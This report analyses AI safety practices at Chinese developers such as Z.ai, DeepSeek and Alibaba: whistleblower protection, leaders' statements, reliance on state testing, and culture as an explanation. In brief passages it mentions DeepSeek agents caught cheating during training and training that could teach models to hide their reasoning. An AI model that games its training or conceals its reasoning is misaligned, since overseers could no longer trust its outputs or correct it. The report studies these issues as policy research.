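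Alibaba promises in its code of ethics not to retaliate against employees who report violations, but its record gives staff some reason to doubt this. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after internal complaints had gone unanswered. Alibaba fired the manager, but it later also fired her, for "spreading false information", and ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. The case is old and unrelated to AI, but engineers might well remember it when deciding whether to report a dangerous model.

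There is no public record of leaks or retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Their staff may have had no complaints, or may have been afraid to speak.

### What leaders say and what their companies do

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has taken the strongest public position of the leaders whose statements the institute examined. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. Some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

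Z.ai's conduct fits these views only in part. It delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, but it also advertised the model's growing skill at training other models, which could bring superintelligence closer. The statement put no limits on present models, so Zhang didn't break his word, and signing it required very little of Z.ai.

Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable. It hasn't published it because the field is changing quickly and many solutions are uncertain. Such a plan would likely need revising, but other companies publish their plans and revise them. Z.ai also agreed that developers should keep a model's reasoning readable and avoid training that teaches it to hide its reasoning. It did not endorse a third principle in the survey, that companies should disclose the training pressures they put on that reasoning.

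DeepSeek's Liang rarely speaks in public, but his silence is weak evidence about his views because Beijing has reportedly issued an instruction on media contact. Jiang reported that Liang repeatedly told investors in private in May that he was committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term can mean different things, and Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally take it to mean "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several.

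Someone who thinks of AGI as a very capable worker might worry more about jobs than about losing control of it. The DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli did so at a state-backed conference in late 2025, where he was optimistic about the technology itself but feared that it would eventually take over all human work and badly disrupt society. Liang has perhaps come closest to publicly addressing loss of control by co-authoring DeepSeek's paper on cheating agents.

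Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks, yet Alibaba has published four technical safety papers and released a free guard model. Z.ai's leaders have spoken more about these risks, but the company had published no technical safety papers by the end of May. This makes leaders' statements a poor way to guess how much safety research a company does, though three companies are too few to prove that the statements are useless.

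### Passivity or division of labour

The Future of Life Institute criticises DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in the same words for relying on the state. It writes that deferring entirely to government guidance is a strategy of "complete passivity" towards the dangers of highly advanced AI. It wants the companies to do their own safety research before rules require it.

The companies' defenders can reply that this is a reasonable division of labour. A government can make every developer run the same test, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. It can also use secret intelligence about attackers and punish companies that cheat. It is arguably better for a government than a chief executive to decide how much danger the public should accept.

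The experience of Western companies gives this reply some support. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If even the companies with the highest grades can't keep such promises under competition, a Chinese developer can fairly say it would rather have a law.

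China also has a growing number of institutions that could do the state's part of safety work. Triolo described a network in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the technical infrastructure for testing while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. The laboratory's OpenCompass system covers hundreds of benchmarks. The laboratory also trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

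But this division of labour works only if the state does its share of the testing. There is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand a model from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Baidu before release, or that its findings automatically affect a model's approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so a company might reasonably hesitate to give an unreleased one to a competitor. The filing gives officials early access but requires no test for weapons or loss of control, so these risks currently go largely untested when a developer leaves them to the state.

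The developer also knows what it put into the training data and sees strange behaviour during training, while officials do not. DeepSeek's engineers caught their agents cheating at that stage, which an inspector who received the finished model months later could not have done. Even under a strict law, some safety work would have to happen inside the company.

So the reply works well for content safety, where the state sets detailed rules and checks the result. It is much weaker for frontier risk, at least until China has binding tests. The institute's charge of "complete passivity" is also too sweeping. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all took precautions against hacking in late 2026 that no published rule required, and Alibaba helped draft the mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content. The phrase fits DeepSeek's public record on weapons risks better than Z.ai's, yet the institute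 used it for both.

### Culture as a circular explanation

Attributing Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 to a cautious culture is circular if the delay is the only evidence of that culture. Such an explanation can't be wrong, because any behaviour can be attributed to a matching culture. If Z.ai had released the weights at once, one could have attributed the release to a culture of openness.

Sorting companies by origin doesn't solve the problem. DeepSeek and Z.ai are each the only member of their group, so the effect of being a university spin-off, for example, can't be separated from Z.ai's other characteristics. Companies in the larger groups also differ from one another. Moonshot tested what its model could do with and without hacking material, while MiniMax's reports to investors don't mention dangerous capabilities. Alibaba has published the weights of many models and a free guard model, but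 ByteDance has kept its leading Doubao models closed.

Culture is also thought to change slowly, so it doesn't explain sudden changes between models well, such as the jump in jailbreak resistance from Kimi K2 to K2.5.

Evidence that predates the behaviour is more useful. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and Zhang signed the superintelligence statement 17 months later. In late 2025, an observer could have correctly predicted from these facts that Z.ai would be the first Chinese developer to publicly delay a release for safety. But the observer would probably also have expected Z.ai to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which it hasn't done. The list of Seoul signatories also wouldn't have helped predict that Moonshot, which never signed, would take one of the best documented precautions.

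Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. The most valuable would be a record of launches that safety staff tried to stop, with the date and outcome of each. Anonymous staff surveys would also help. The institute suggests that in a healthy company at least 70% of staff would agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Old job advertisements are easier to get. If a company advertised for biosecurity specialists six months before a release, it probably intended to test for biological risks, regardless of what it later published.

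Changes of ownership or organisation can also test whether they affect safety practices, if people make their predictions in advance. If state investors make DeepSeek more careful about frontier risk, V4.1-Pro should come with tests that V4 lacked. If ByteDance's new department is more than a renamed data team, the company should soon report what it removed from Doubao's training data or which dangerous abilities it tested. Even then, new rules or a more capable model could be the cause, so each company would need to be compared with a rival that faced the same rules but didn't make the same change.
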